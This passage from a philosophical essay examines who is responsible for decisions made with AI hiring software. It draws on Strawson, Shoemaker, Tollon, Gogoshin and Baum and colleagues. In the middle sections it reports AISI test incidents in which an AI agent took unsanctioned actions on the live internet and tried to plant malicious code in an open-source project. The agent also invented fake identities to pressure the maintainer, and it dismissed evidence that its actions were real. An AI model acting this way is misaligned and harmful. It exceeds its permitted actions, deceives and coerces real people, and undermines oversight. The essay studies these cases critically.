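For adults, Gogoshin's evidence is less encouraging about blame. She cites work by Hanna Pickard showing that blame makes it harder for people with addictions to change their behaviour, and that holding them responsible without blaming them works better. She also retells two stories from the philosopher Bruce Waller. In Toyota's early years, managers blamed individual workers for assembly-line mistakes and sacked them. Workers hid their mistakes or passed them on, and small faults became large ones. The company later began to treat a reported problem as a valuable contribution and look for its deeper causes, and it became known for high quality. Air traffic controllers made far fewer errors after a similar change.

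Both stories compare one organisation before and after a reform, so other changes may have contributed. A manager who sacks a worker on the spot also isn't having the kind of exchange McGeer describes, in which the worker could have answered that the machine was at fault. Toyota's later practice, in which managers wanted to hear what had gone wrong, is arguably closer to it. Still, the stories complicate Baum and colleagues' suggestion that people decide more carefully when they can expect blame for a bad decision, because they may also take more care to conceal one. If Herbert's company punishes managers whenever an audit finds bias in their decisions, a manager who begins to suspect the rankings has a good reason to keep quiet.

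## Whether an AI system that explains can bear responsibility

Suppose the hiring software comes with a chatbot, which told Herbert in fluent, friendly English that April had too little experience for the post, and he believed it. When April finds out, she may well resent the chatbot too, and not only Herbert, because it gave him a bad reason to reject her and presented it persuasively. Rohlfing and colleagues expect people to react this way as AI explainers adapt more closely to them, and suggest that such a system might act as a marginal agent.

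### From partner to marginal agent

Their argument has roughly six steps:

1. AI explainers are becoming more adaptive, so people will come to consider them partners.
2. Both partners take on roles in the dialogue, and take responsibility for those roles.
3. The roles lead the human partner to have reactive attitudes towards the AI, much like those people have towards one another.
4. An agent needs agential capacities to exercise the responsibility that goes with a role.
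5. People can therefore expect an AI explainer to act responsibly, but its normative capacities are limited, so it may act as a marginal agent.
6. Others can scaffold a marginal agent's capacities, and also its knowledge of how the interaction is structured.

Rohlfing and colleagues offer attributability, answerability and accountability as structures that can help organise responsibility for decisions people make with AI assistance. In their argument, a structure links each partner's actions to the other's as stimulus and response, in pursuit of a goal.

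Steps 1 and 3 are predictions about people, and they may well come true. Partnership is also partly a matter of definition here, since Rohlfing and colleagues define sXAI as having two active partners, one human and one AI. Step 4 is about what an agent would need. None of these steps is a reason to think that an AI explainer meets that requirement, so step 5 needs separate support. The gap is easy to miss because "expect" can express a prediction, as when I expect a train to be on time, or a demand, as when I expect a friend to keep a promise. An engineer can justify a prediction about an AI system by testing it, but Strawson's reactive attitudes rest on expectation in the sense of a demand.

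The argument also changes Shoemaker's theory, in which each kind of responsibility depends on a capacity. Someone who lacks the capacity isn't responsible in that way, however the conversation goes. But a system could take its turn in a structure without having the capacity. A chatbot that answers whenever Herbert types "Why?" is taking part in an exchange structured like answerability, but that alone doesn't make it answerable. The three structures may still be useful for arranging who has to explain what to whom. To be a marginal agent in Shoemaker's sense, though, a system must have at least one of the capacities.

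### What comes with a role

In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues retell an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour. When people keep leaving a door open, the building's owner can put up a sign, hire a porter or fit a mechanism that closes it. Latour treats humans and things as equals when describing what happens, because each changes what the others do. He even gives moral credit to the bulky key chains that make hotel guests hand in their keys before going out.

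The porter and the mechanism both keep the door closed, but only the porter can neglect the job. The owner can reproach him if he wanders off, but if the mechanism jams, the owner has to get it repaired, and anyone the door hits will complain to the owner. When the machine takes over the porter's work, the duty of keeping the door closed passes to the owner.

An AI explainer does far more than a door-closer, since it can ask Herbert whether he has understood and try again if he hasn't. On Hulstijn's account, an agent has to qualify for a role, and knowing the subject and noticing when a listener is lost might be enough to qualify for explaining. But a developer can write both abilities into a specification, and a system that falls short of the specification is defective. "The explainer must check understanding" would then be a requirement like "the brakes must hold on a steep hill". The duty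 would be moral only if the explainer could see Herbert's confusion as a reason to help him, and giving it the role doesn't give it that ability.

A role also limits what someone is responsible for. A press officer who explains why the council is closing a library has to be accurate and answer questions, but she isn't to blame for the closure. Similarly, a chatbot that explains another system's ranking wouldn't be responsible for the ranking, even if it were fully responsible for its explanations. It would share in the wrong done to April only if its own explanation misled Herbert, as in the story about her experience, or if the same system both ranked her and explained the ranking.

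### What anger at a system shows

People's resentment of a machine doesn't by itself show that the machine is responsible, even though Strawson studied responsibility through reactive attitudes such as resentment. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, asks whether the resentment fits. He describes trying to buy discounted running shoes on his phone and missing the offer because the phone shows an error as he places the order. He has a reason to be angry, because the phone frustrated his goal. But anger at an agent includes an urge to confront or retaliate, which makes no sense with a phone. Deciding that the anger doesn't fit may not make it go away.

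Manufacturers can also produce such feelings deliberately. PARO is a robot seal for patients in hospitals and nursing homes, and its makers advertise that it "responds as if it is alive". People grow attached to it, and we can learn a lot from their attachment about the patients and the seal's design, but very little about whether the seal can return it. A friendly explainer raises the same problem, and the book that Rohlfing and colleagues edited includes a chapter on whether adaptive, social explanations make deception and manipulation easier.

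Some sociologists would say that whether an AI system can bear responsibility is the wrong question. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property an individual has more or less of, and that researchers should study when people attribute it to AI. They cite an experiment in which the same kind of chatbot seemed like an agent to some participants and not to others. On their view, no fact beyond these attributions determines which participants were right.

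That makes Timaite and Castelle's position vulnerable to McGeer's complaint about the court that tried the rats of Autun, since it becomes hard to say that a whole community has made a mistake. It also fits poorly with their political worry that companies have an incentive to persuade the public that AI models are agents, because blame can then move away from the people who build them. They seem to worry that the wrong party will be blamed, which assumes that there is a right one. They could reply that a society should consider who will escape blame when it chooses its attributions. That is sensible, but the society then needs reasons for its choice, and what the system can do is an obvious source of them.

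*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) applies the same worry to explanations. A system that explains its decisions afterwards could look like a blameworthy agent and so obscure the developers' part in those decisions. The chatbot could then make it harder for April to find the right people to complain to, even though supporters of explainable AI hope explanations will help maintain accountability.

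Reactions to machines also matter to victims because, as Rebera (2024) argues in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, people make sense of a harm partly by adjusting their reactive attitudes as they learn more. If April learns that Herbert knew nothing of the bias, she can stop resenting him for it, and if she learns that he laughed about her application, she can go on resenting him. With an AI agent, this process may fail. She may learn that the chatbot's explanation was false and still have no idea whether it makes sense to ask what the chatbot was trying to do. Rebera calls this inability to make sense of the original injury a hermeneutic harm, which the victim suffers in addition to the injury itself. It can occur even if somebody turns out to be responsible.

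So step 3 of the argument may be true and still be a reason for caution. A chatbot that invites resentment but can't respond to it may leave April worse off than a plain list of factors would. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, philosophers still disagree about how much weight the reactive attitudes should carry in a theory of responsibility. But even philosophers who give them great weight must allow exemptions, as Strawson did, so they can't treat every feeling of resentment as proof that its target is responsible.

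### The case for human-only agency

Fritz and colleagues would reserve the words "agent" and "moral agency" for human beings. They start by distinguishing two ways to explain an open window, by a purpose ("she opened it to air the room") or by a cause ("a gust of wind blew against it"). They lean towards philosophers who hold that nobody can translate purposes into causes without losing something, and that human beings are free in deciding what to do. They then examine three attempts to extend the word "agent" to computers.

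Luciano Floridi counts something as an agent if, described abstractly enough, it is interactive, autonomous and adaptive. Software that reads CVs and learns to rate them passes this test if the observer sees only its inputs and outputs. If its ratings have morally good or bad effects, Floridi counts it as a moral agent too. He calls it "accountable", meaning that people can modify, disconnect or delete it, but not responsible, since it has no intentions. Fritz and colleagues reply that people can do all this to faulty software without calling it a moral agent, just as they can clear up after an avalanche without calling the avalanche one. They also think the label is harmful because Floridi sets human intentions aside and then says that the machine isn't responsible either, which excuses the people behind it too early.

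Deborah Johnson's view is closer to that of Fritz and colleagues. She distinguishes the causal agency of things, the intentional agency of people, and a "triadic" agency that arises when a user delegates a task to designers, the designers build a system, and the system helps achieve the user's goal. She holds that only people are responsible. Fritz and colleagues agree with nearly all of this, but object mainly to calling all three "agency", because they think "cause" or "factor" would be clearer for the machine.

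Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that moral agency belongs to people and technology in combination. Hiring software that puts April at the bottom of its list shapes how Herbert sees her when he reads her file, and what he does. Fritz and colleagues think this describes the situation well. But Verbeek also holds that intention and freedom come from the combination, which makes it very hard to say what any particular person is responsible for.

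Their practical case is strong. Each of the three theories can explain how software contributed to a harm without the label "moral agent", which can confuse people about whom to hold responsible. Their distinction between purposes and causes is less secure now that AI agents carry out long plans. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet by AI agents it was testing on cybersecurity challenges. In the most serious case, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. It is very natural to say that the agent created the identities in order to make the code look trustworthy, which makes it closer to the woman than to the wind in the window test.

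Fritz and colleagues could say that a system has purposes only figuratively, as when we say that water seeks its own level. That is harder to maintain when attributing purposes to the system is the only practical way to predict what it will do next. They could also insist that a real purpose requires freedom, but then they need to say what freedom is, and Strawson hoped to explain responsibility without settling that. Having a purpose is also not enough for responsibility, since a fox hunting hens has a purpose but isn't responsible for killing them. I think their argument gives a good reason to be careful with the word "agent", but it doesn't show that no machine could become responsible.

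### Robots that keep the rules

A robot could also count as responsible because the standard for people is lower than philosophers suppose. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) argues that praise and blame in practice depend on whether people behave as their community demands, since nobody can see another person's reasons directly.

Her example is a man who promises to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents him. The resentment gives the man new reasons to apologise and to avoid doing it again, but the reason he ignored was the promise, which would have counted even if his friend had never found out. Resentment makes it unpleasant to break promises, just as praise makes it pleasant to keep them. Gogoshin concludes that people are "programming one another" to follow rules, and that the behaviour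 can continue after the reward or unpleasantness has ended.

If that is all our practices require, a robot that reliably follows the moral rules around it meets the standard too. It would lack moral autonomy, the ability to act for moral reasons as such, but Gogoshin thinks that a definition requiring this ability would also exclude many people we hold responsible. Anyone who dislikes this result can add another condition for membership of the moral community, such as sentience. Gogoshin doesn't argue that robots should have the same rights as people.

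This fits badly with Strawson's own example, in which people resent a contemptuous tread on the hand but not an accidental one, even if the two look much the same. People have to infer contempt from behaviour, as Gogoshin points out, and they often get it wrong. But a doctor also infers an infection from a fever, and she treats the infection. Our practices likewise seem aimed at attitudes, even though the evidence for those attitudes is behaviour.

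Gogoshin also describes a more demanding proposal by Christian List, that an artificial agent could be responsible if it could make moral judgments about its options and respond correctly to those judgments, obtain the information it needs, and control what it chooses. Companies can meet the first condition through compliance departments and ethics committees, so List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet it too. The comparison with companies is less helpful for Herbert's chatbot, because if a committee at the company that runs the chatbot makes the moral judgments, the company seems to be the responsible agent.

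Even Gogoshin's standard is demanding for present systems, because she writes only of robots that follow the rules reliably. The 19 unsanctioned actions came from 122 attempts at two challenges, according to a passage from AISI's report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. That is well short of reliable, though it isn't an estimate of how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

### Shoemaker's three capacities in the models of 2026

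Tollon considers the three kinds of responsibility and exempts AI from each. He was writing in 2022, and some of his reasons hold up better today than others.

Attributability requires a character made up of cares and commitments. Tollon says that machines don't care about anything, and that any values they stand for come from the people who designed and deployed them. The second point proves little by itself, since a nurse's patience is her own even if she got it from her mother. It matters more whether a model has stable dispositions that show up across very different situations, as a person's commitments do.

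Anthropic reviewed incidents in its cybersecurity tests and found two faults that recurred with varying severity. One was recklessness, meaning that Claude was willing to do harm in order to finish a task. The company had already described milder forms of both faults in system cards, the documents it publishes about its models.

So a disposition that a model acquires in one setting can affect its conduct in another, which is some evidence that the model has something that works like a commitment. It isn't evidence that the model has cares, which Shoemaker takes to be emotional dispositions. It also doesn't show that the model acts on the reasons in the training documents, because the model might have learned from them to imitate a well-behaved character without those reasons affecting what it does.

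To be answerable, an agent must be able to treat the considerations against an action as reasons. Tollon distinguishes explaining a decision, which means describing how the system reached it, from justifying it by standards outside the system. He thought AI could offer only technical explanations and therefore had no judgment to assess. That no longer describes what models can produce. A current model can readily argue that April's experience is too short for the post, and then argue the other side. It is still an open question whether the reasons it states are connected to what it does.

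The developer can test what the chatbot told Herbert about April's experience by adding five years to the experience in her file, changing nothing else and running the ranking again. If she stays at the bottom, her lack of experience wasn't what put her there, however sensible that explanation sounded. Tollon discusses a more modest standard, Daniel Tigard's "technological answerability", which only requires a system to recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it. A streaming service could meet it by telling viewers why it suggested a programme. But Tollon also warns that companies might supply answers that satisfy people while glossing over ethical problems, as an explanation that failed the developer's test would.

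There are signs that the reasons AI agents give when acting on their own don't always match what drives their conduct. The other fault Anthropic found was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. A model that interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task may give "this is only a simulation" as a reason when something else is driving its conduct. People do this too. The finding concerns particular incidents and doesn't show how often such reasoning occurs elsewhere.

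According to another passage that Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model in AISI's tests recognised that it was acting against real people. It may have attacked because it mistakenly thought nobody real would be hurt, and might have stopped if it had known otherwise. Or it may have known that the maintainer was a real person and attacked anyway.

If the model knew the target was a real person, that would count against its answerability, though not conclusively, since the prejudiced Herbert also failed to act on a reason he could recognise. Researchers can look into this by repeating a task with and without a clear statement that the target is a real person. This repeats the file test with a moral reason in place of April's experience. If the statement did not change what a model did, the model's ability to say why such attacks are wrong would be poor evidence that it treats the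 harm as a reason.

Accountability requires regard for other people. Tollon denies that AI systems can weigh anyone's interests or take up anyone's perspective. A current model can describe very well how a harassed maintainer might feel, but so could one of Shoemaker's psychopaths, who know what other people want and don't see it as mattering. The agent that invented people to pressure a stranger gave little sign that the stranger's interests mattered to it, although it may not have realised that the stranger was real. Shoemaker's other form of empathy is feeling what someone else feels. Tollon assumes that no existing AI is conscious, and none of these incidents is evidence either way. A chatbot could easily write April a moving apology, but that would not show that it had understood what she lost.

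The case for calling these models marginal agents is therefore strongest for answerability, but it is incomplete even there. The models can produce reasons for and against an action, which is more than Tollon allowed, but it is far from clear that those reasons reliably guide what the models do. In step 5 of their argument, Rohlfing and colleagues claim only that an AI explainer "might" act as a marginal agent, and the evidence so far doesn't support a stronger claim.

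### A child and a model

If a model has only the beginnings of a capacity, scaffolding might supply the rest, as it does for children. Tollon says adults punish small children because it helps them develop, not because they deserve it. In his view, adults then regard the child in a sense as a natural object that isn't yet responsible. This leaves out that adults also give children reasons. In Brandenburg's example, a father on a train gives his son a reason that the boy can check by looking at the other passengers.

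Herbert can correct a chatbot in much the same words. If he tells it that its account of April's experience was wrong and unfair to her, it may apologise and give a better explanation, and the correction may improve its answers for the rest of the conversation. But a conversation doesn't normally change the underlying model. Unless the product stores the correction or the developer uses it in training, the next manager will use a chatbot with the same fault. The chatbot resembles Earl in this respect, since apologising to his mother probably didn't make him any better at noticing her tears.

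A lasting change in the model usually has to come from the developer. Training can alter every copy at once, unlike a parent's rebuke, but it also means that someone other than the person complaining decides what the model learns from the complaint. The boy on the train hears his father's reason and can argue with it, whereas April's complaint has to go through Herbert's company and then the developer, and either may decide that it isn't worth acting on. McGeer's exchange of resentment and reply can still take place between April and the people at Herbert's company and the developer.

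Gogoshin would say that children and models are more alike than this suggests, because blame works on people largely by conditioning. But she accepts that this conditioning depends, at least at first, on people's sensitivity to approval and disapproval, and a chatbot may not be pleased by one or hurt by the other. Its developer can still train it to behave differently, so on her view the difference matters little as long as the machine ends up following the rules.

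Gogoshin also points out that a mature wrongdoer usually knows the reason he is ignoring, so he learns nothing new about it from others' resentment, whereas a child may be hearing the reason for the first time when rebuked. A current model is more like the adult. It can already explain why it is wrong to mislead Herbert about April, so repeating the reason may add little. But it may lack a reliable tendency to act on the reason, which is harder to supply in conversation.

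A rebuke conveys more than a bare refusal. The maintainer stopped that attack by rejecting the malicious code, but with a rebuke would also have told the offender who might have suffered and why it matters. After only a refusal, an agent could learn either to leave strangers alone or to disguise the code better.

Rohlfing and colleagues also mention a second kind of scaffolding, which builds up an agent's knowledge of how the interaction is structured. This kind is much easier to provide. A developer can tell an explainer what the conversation is for, what Herbert has to decide and when to check that he has understood. This would probably make the system better at explaining, as a manual makes a new employee better at a job, but it would not give the system any regard for Herbert or April.

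The benefits also go to different people. A child who learns to respond to reasons gains friendships, trust and eventually a say in how others treat him. People with dementia or intellectual disabilities also gain a great deal when others help them keep their relationships. When Herbert patiently corrects a chatbot, the developer gets a better product and later users may get better explanations, but it is unclear whether the chatbot gains anything. Parents also give up control as a child becomes able to answer for himself, whereas a developer can still retrain, restrict or withdraw a model, however well it learns to explain itself.

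## What a person must know to answer for a decision made on AI advice

If the chatbot can't answer for what it told Herbert, April has to look for a person who can. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) sets out a long-standing rule for harm involving machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does while it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible when it doesn't. A man who burns down his house with an ordinary candle has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, he can blame the manufacturer. The rule is fair because the user knows, from the manual or from common knowledge, what the thing will do, and so has control over it.

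Matthias argues that machines that learn are an exception to this rule, because no manual can specify what a machine will do once it changes its own behaviour in use. In one of his examples, a lift in an office tower learns from traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive stuck for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, even if it can prove that waiting times will approach a minimum in the long run. The lift learns by trial and error, so it will make errors even if it is well built. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face cases in which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

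A hiring system can create the same difficulty even if it stops learning once it is deployed, because nobody can inspect it and see what it learned in training. Long before they used AI, large organisations also caused harms that no individual could foresee. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) therefore treat learning as one of several causes of responsibility gaps, and distinguish four kinds of gap.

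| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain her own reasons to others | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A government that bases decisions on a private company's software |
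| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Engineers or managers who look only at the technical benefits of AI |

These labels differ from Shoemaker's. Culpability concerns blame, so it is close to his accountability. "Moral accountability" here means the duty to explain one's reasons, which is closer to his answerability. In his terms, April may find that nobody is accountable for discriminating against her, and that nobody is answerable either, since Herbert can't tell her why the system put her last.

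### Doubts about the gap

Some philosophers deny that AI creates a responsibility gap, and others accept the gap but think it harmless. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues both that autonomous systems don't necessarily lead to a gap and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

Some people deny that there is a responsibility gap because somebody chose to use the machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept this argument in some cases. A military commander with enough knowledge and training who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable when it unlawfully kills civilians. So can a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. The argument rules out many supposed gaps, but only where someone knew of the danger or should have found out. Baum and colleagues point out that developers often can't test hiring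 software for bias, because their data don't record characteristics such as sexual orientation. The overall statistics may also look fine while the software disadvantages one group.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016), whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, think society can accept some responsibility gaps. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable, and people accept this as long as the engineers took reasonable precautions. They say society must reduce the total risk from a technology and minimise the risk to each person it affects. If engineers make failures as rare as is technologically feasible, Simpson and Müller consider it acceptable that the remaining accidents are nobody's fault.

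Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the hard question of what counts as reasonable precautions for a system whose behaviour emerges from training and from many people's contributions. They also object to leaving the standard to engineers. Courts used to defer to doctors about what counts as negligent medicine, but have moved away from this in recent decades because professional opinion can be biased towards the profession's own interests.

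The bridge example is also a problem for the contrast Baum and colleagues draw between April and Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. That contrast depends on the many people who set up and used the hiring system. But many people also build and maintain a bridge, and when it collapses despite their care, most of us can accept that nobody is to blame. Human involvement is therefore not enough to show that someone ought to be blameworthy. A better reason to object on April's behalf is that the company could easily have had somebody look at her application and understand why she was about to lose the job.

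### From a person to blame to an explanation

Baum and colleagues argue for such an arrangement in five steps:

1. When an important decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who is accountable for it.
2. Often the best way to ensure this is to have the system only recommend, and to leave the decision to a person, known as a human in the loop.
3. She is accountable only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the relevant descriptions.
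4. If she can't find out why the system made its recommendation, she is often not in that position.
5. She therefore needs an explanation of the recommendation, and one that gives reasons serves her best.

Baum and colleagues support the first step with an argument from incentives and an argument from justice. One objection to the incentive argument is that developers can also expect blame, so they already have a motive to take care. Baum and colleagues reply that the many companies using the software could then apply it as carelessly as they liked, provided it stayed on the market. The argument from justice is that April should be able to demand that someone own up, apologise and make amends. They grant that it would help her to have someone who is only answerable, meaning someone who can state the reasons for the decision and regret it, but they think a victim of discrimination should also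 be able to feel fitting resentment towards someone.

The argument from justice is awkward because a company doesn't help April by involving Herbert in the decision merely so that she has someone to resent. It helps her if Herbert can spot the bias and stop it, and then she may have nothing to resent. The incentive argument is more convincing, but blame can motivate Herbert to be careful only if care would make a difference, and for that he needs a way to tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

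The second step needs a defence because April might instead blame the executive who bought the system or the people who built it. They would be at most indirectly responsible, for an earlier failure that led to her rejection. With so many contributors, it may be impossible to identify the one who failed, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen the result. The system may be the least biased that anyone could build, and less biased than any manager, in which case nobody did wrong by building or buying it. A human in the loop is much easier to identify. Baum and colleagues make exceptions for trivial decisions, such as film recommendations, and for some that must be made too fast to hand over to a person, such as a self-driving car's in an emergency.

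Matthias had already rejected the idea of a human checker. He discusses software that identifies lung cancer under the microscope in places without an experienced pathologist, and argues that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. This is a good objection in a remote clinic, but not in Herbert's case, because he is at his desk anyway. Matthias also says that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do, and Herbert could easily be in that position.

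A person isn't responsible just because she is easy to find. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car with an operator on board killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Baum and colleagues call the operator the most salient candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against both scapegoating the driver for an avoidable crash and blaming nobody. The third step partly protects the person in the loop, because she isn't accountable for what she had no way of knowing.

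The fourth step is clearest when Herbert follows the biased recommendation. If an explanation listed April's race among the system's grounds, he would be in a position to know that following the recommendation was discrimination. More probably, it would list her old university, her hobbies and her postcode. These look irrelevant, so a manager who knows that hiring software can be biased might wonder whether the university is a historically Black one, and compare April with similar candidates from elsewhere. He might still be unsure whether the system discriminates, but he would have reason to suspect it. Baum and colleagues suggest that if he didn't know software can discriminate in this way, the person who should have told him may be indirectly responsible.

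### When Herbert and the system disagree

In a fuller version of the story, Herbert reads the ten leading applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive, so he could reasonably change his mind. The system does not include her in its top three.

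The system may have a bug or a bias, or it may have detected something Herbert missed, such as a tendency for applicants with April's combination of strengths to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't weigh the system's grounds against his own, and Baum and colleagues conclude that whatever he decides will be arbitrary. He doesn't know whether he would wrong April by rejecting her or harm the company by keeping her in. Even if he wanted to sabotage the company by hiring badly, he couldn't tell which choice would harm it.

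They think this means unexplained advice has no good use. If Herbert and the system agree, the advice changes nothing. Herbert is there to be responsible for the decision, but if he and the system disagree and his reasons aren't conclusive, the advice deprives him of the knowledge he needs to be responsible.

"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for Herbert's decision if he knows how often he and the system are each right. Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a track record can help, but add that the two records may be equally good and that a record is hard to establish for a task like hiring. A simple calculation shows how much a record could help him decide if he had one.

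Suppose the question is whether an applicant belongs on the shortlist, yes or no. Herbert is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

- the system is right and Herbert is wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- Herbert is right and the system is wrong: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

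They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the system is right in about 69% of those (0.18/0.26), so Herbert should side with the system if he has nothing else to go on. If he were as accurate as the system, the figure would be 50% and the record would not help him choose. When the two agree, they are right about 97% of the time (0.72/0.74), so Herbert can be much more confident than he could be alone.

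However, if he sides with the system in every disagreement, his judgment never changes an outcome, and the decisions will be right 90% of the time, the same as without him. He can improve on that only if he can tell which disagreements he is right about, and an explanation might help him do that. But he would have to pick the right side more than 69% of the time, because he could achieve that by always deferring. If the explanations let him pick the right side 80% of the time, overall accuracy would rise to about 93%. If he managed only 60%, it would fall to about 88%, which is worse than letting the software decide alone. Only experiments can show which is more likely.

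The 69% is also an average over all applicants, so it may not apply to April. Suppose that one applicant in ten is a Black woman, and that the system is right about 60% of these women and about 93% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. If Herbert is right 80% of the time about both groups, then when he and the system disagree about a Black woman, the system is right only about 27% of the time (0.12/0.44), and he should trust his own judgment. A manager who knows only the overall record would defer to the system even about the applicants it judges least accurately. A separate record for Black women would solve this, if the company had the data, but the system might do even worse with a smaller group that has too few past cases to measure. The average also combines disagreements in which the system would reject someone Herbert wants with those in which it would keep someone he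 doesn't, and the system may be right more often in one kind than in the other.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful as well. Developers train hiring software on past decisions, so it may have learned some of its mistakes from managers like Herbert. The table keeps the two accuracies at 80% and 90% and varies how often Herbert and the software are both wrong about the same applicant.

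| Both wrong, as a share of all cases | How often they disagree | System right when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 69% | 3% |
| 6% | 18% | 78% | 7% |
| 10% (Herbert shares all the system's errors) | 10% | 100% | 11% |

The more errors Herbert and the system share, the more reason he has to defer to it when they disagree, and the less their agreement shows that a ranking is right. If both undervalue Black women, he will see nothing odd about April's low ranking, so the disagreement that Baum and colleagues describe will never arise. An explanation could still reveal the bias, but only if Herbert reads it when he has no doubts about the ranking.

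Matthias dismisses statistics here. He says that even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, that doesn't guarantee against errors, and so it doesn't settle who is responsible. Demanding a guarantee asks for too much, since people are often responsible for risks they take knowingly. If Herbert knows the records and rejects April, he knows that he may be rejecting someone who belongs on the shortlist, and he can be accountable for taking that risk. But he still isn't in a position to know that he is discriminating. He could also tell April very little, only that the software is usually right when it disagrees with him.

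### What an explanation in terms of reasons contains

Baum and colleagues recommend reason explanations, which state the considerations that counted for or against a decision. They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are considerations the agent relied on, whether or not they were true. If someone eats spinach because she wrongly believes it is a good source of iron, that belief is still her motivating reason. An explanation of a recommendation should give the system's motivating reasons, because Herbert wants to catch its mistakes. A piece of information counts as the system's reason if it played the right part in producing the output, even if the system isn't aware of anything.

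With the reasons in front of him, Herbert can work out whether he and the system differ on a fact or treat the same facts differently. If the system rates April as less experienced than the other candidates and he thinks she is more experienced, they differ on a fact, and he can check her file.

In the most elaborate example, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as a disabler, Baum and colleagues' term for a consideration that cancels another reason, here the value of the degree. It also counts the bribe against April as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples in this version, agrees that the degree no longer counts, but he takes the bribe as a reason to hire her because a rich and well-connected family could be useful to the company. An explanation that sets out both roles of the bribe shows him exactly where his reasoning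 differs from the system's. Whether he then changes his mind or hires April for his own bad reason, he is accountable for the decision.

A different kind of explanation identifies what would have changed the result, for example that the system would have recommended April if her mother hadn't bribed Yale. This is true in the example, but Herbert can't tell from it whether the bribe cancelled the degree, counted against April, or both. He agrees with only one of these two uses of the bribe, so he still has to find out how the system used it.

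Extracting reasons from a neural network is hard. The network may have no process that resembles reasoning, or the process may be inaccessible or too complicated for people to grasp. Baum and colleagues propose approximating it, much as an existing method called LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour on inputs close to the one in question. If the simple model shows that the system labelled an animal a wolf because there was snow in the picture, something is wrong with the system. Baum and colleagues add that the reasons people give for their own actions also approximate far more complex processes. That is fair, but the approximation has to keep whatever matters to the decision. A summary of the system's grounds that left out April's postcode could be useless to Herbert even if the rest of it were accurate.

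### Relying on experts

People often act responsibly on advice without understanding the reasons for it. A patient takes the tablets her doctor prescribes without knowing the chemistry, and if they make her ill, nobody thinks she was wrong to trust him. If she doesn't need an explanation, it is unclear why Herbert should need one from accredited software.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) argue that only a moral agent can give and evaluate reasons in a conversation. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to perform an action. Most people who have considered the matter deny that machines are moral agents. If they are right, an AI system's output isn't testimony, and people can't treat it as a reason for belief in the way they treat a doctor's word.

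This separates software from doctors, but people also rely responsibly on thermometers, which make no assertions. To do so, they need evidence that the thermometer measures temperature accurately. Herbert could treat the hiring system as an instrument too, if someone could show that it measures how good the candidates are. Baum and colleagues can accept most of this, because on their account the system only supplies information and Herbert does the evaluating.

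The comparison with experts also fails in a way that matters more to April. A patient can hold a doctor responsible for bad advice. Similarly, if a consultant wrongly told Herbert that April had poor references, April could be angry with the consultant even if Herbert was right to believe him. When the adviser is a machine, no one bears the adviser's share of responsibility unless someone at the company or the developer takes it on. So even if Herbert is as reasonable in trusting the software as in trusting the consultant, April is worse off with the software.

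### Explanations that nobody can check

Methods such as LIME attach a second model to an opaque one to explain individual outputs. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) argues that such explanations have no ethical value. He asks whether anyone can check the output itself. If a system labels a picture as containing a cat, we can look at the picture. If it classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can do a biopsy, and once she has the result, the reason for the system's classification makes no ethical difference.

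Nobody can check in this way whether April was the best candidate, because even if the person who got the job does it very well, somebody else might have done it better. An explanation would be valuable here because people need to evaluate the considerations behind the choice, but Robbins thinks explainable AI can't reliably provide them. Developers use machine learning to find patterns that people can't put into words, so an explanation in words is a kind of translation. Someone who knows no German can't tell how well a German sentence has been translated. Robbins compares the explaining model to an outside committee that guesses why a hiring committee chose someone, knowing only the applications and the result.

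His division between outputs is less clear than it seems. A doctor will do a biopsy if the system classifies a mole as cancerous. If it wrongly classifies the mole as harmless, she may not do one, and nobody will discover the mistake until later. An explanation could give her a reason to examine the mole again.

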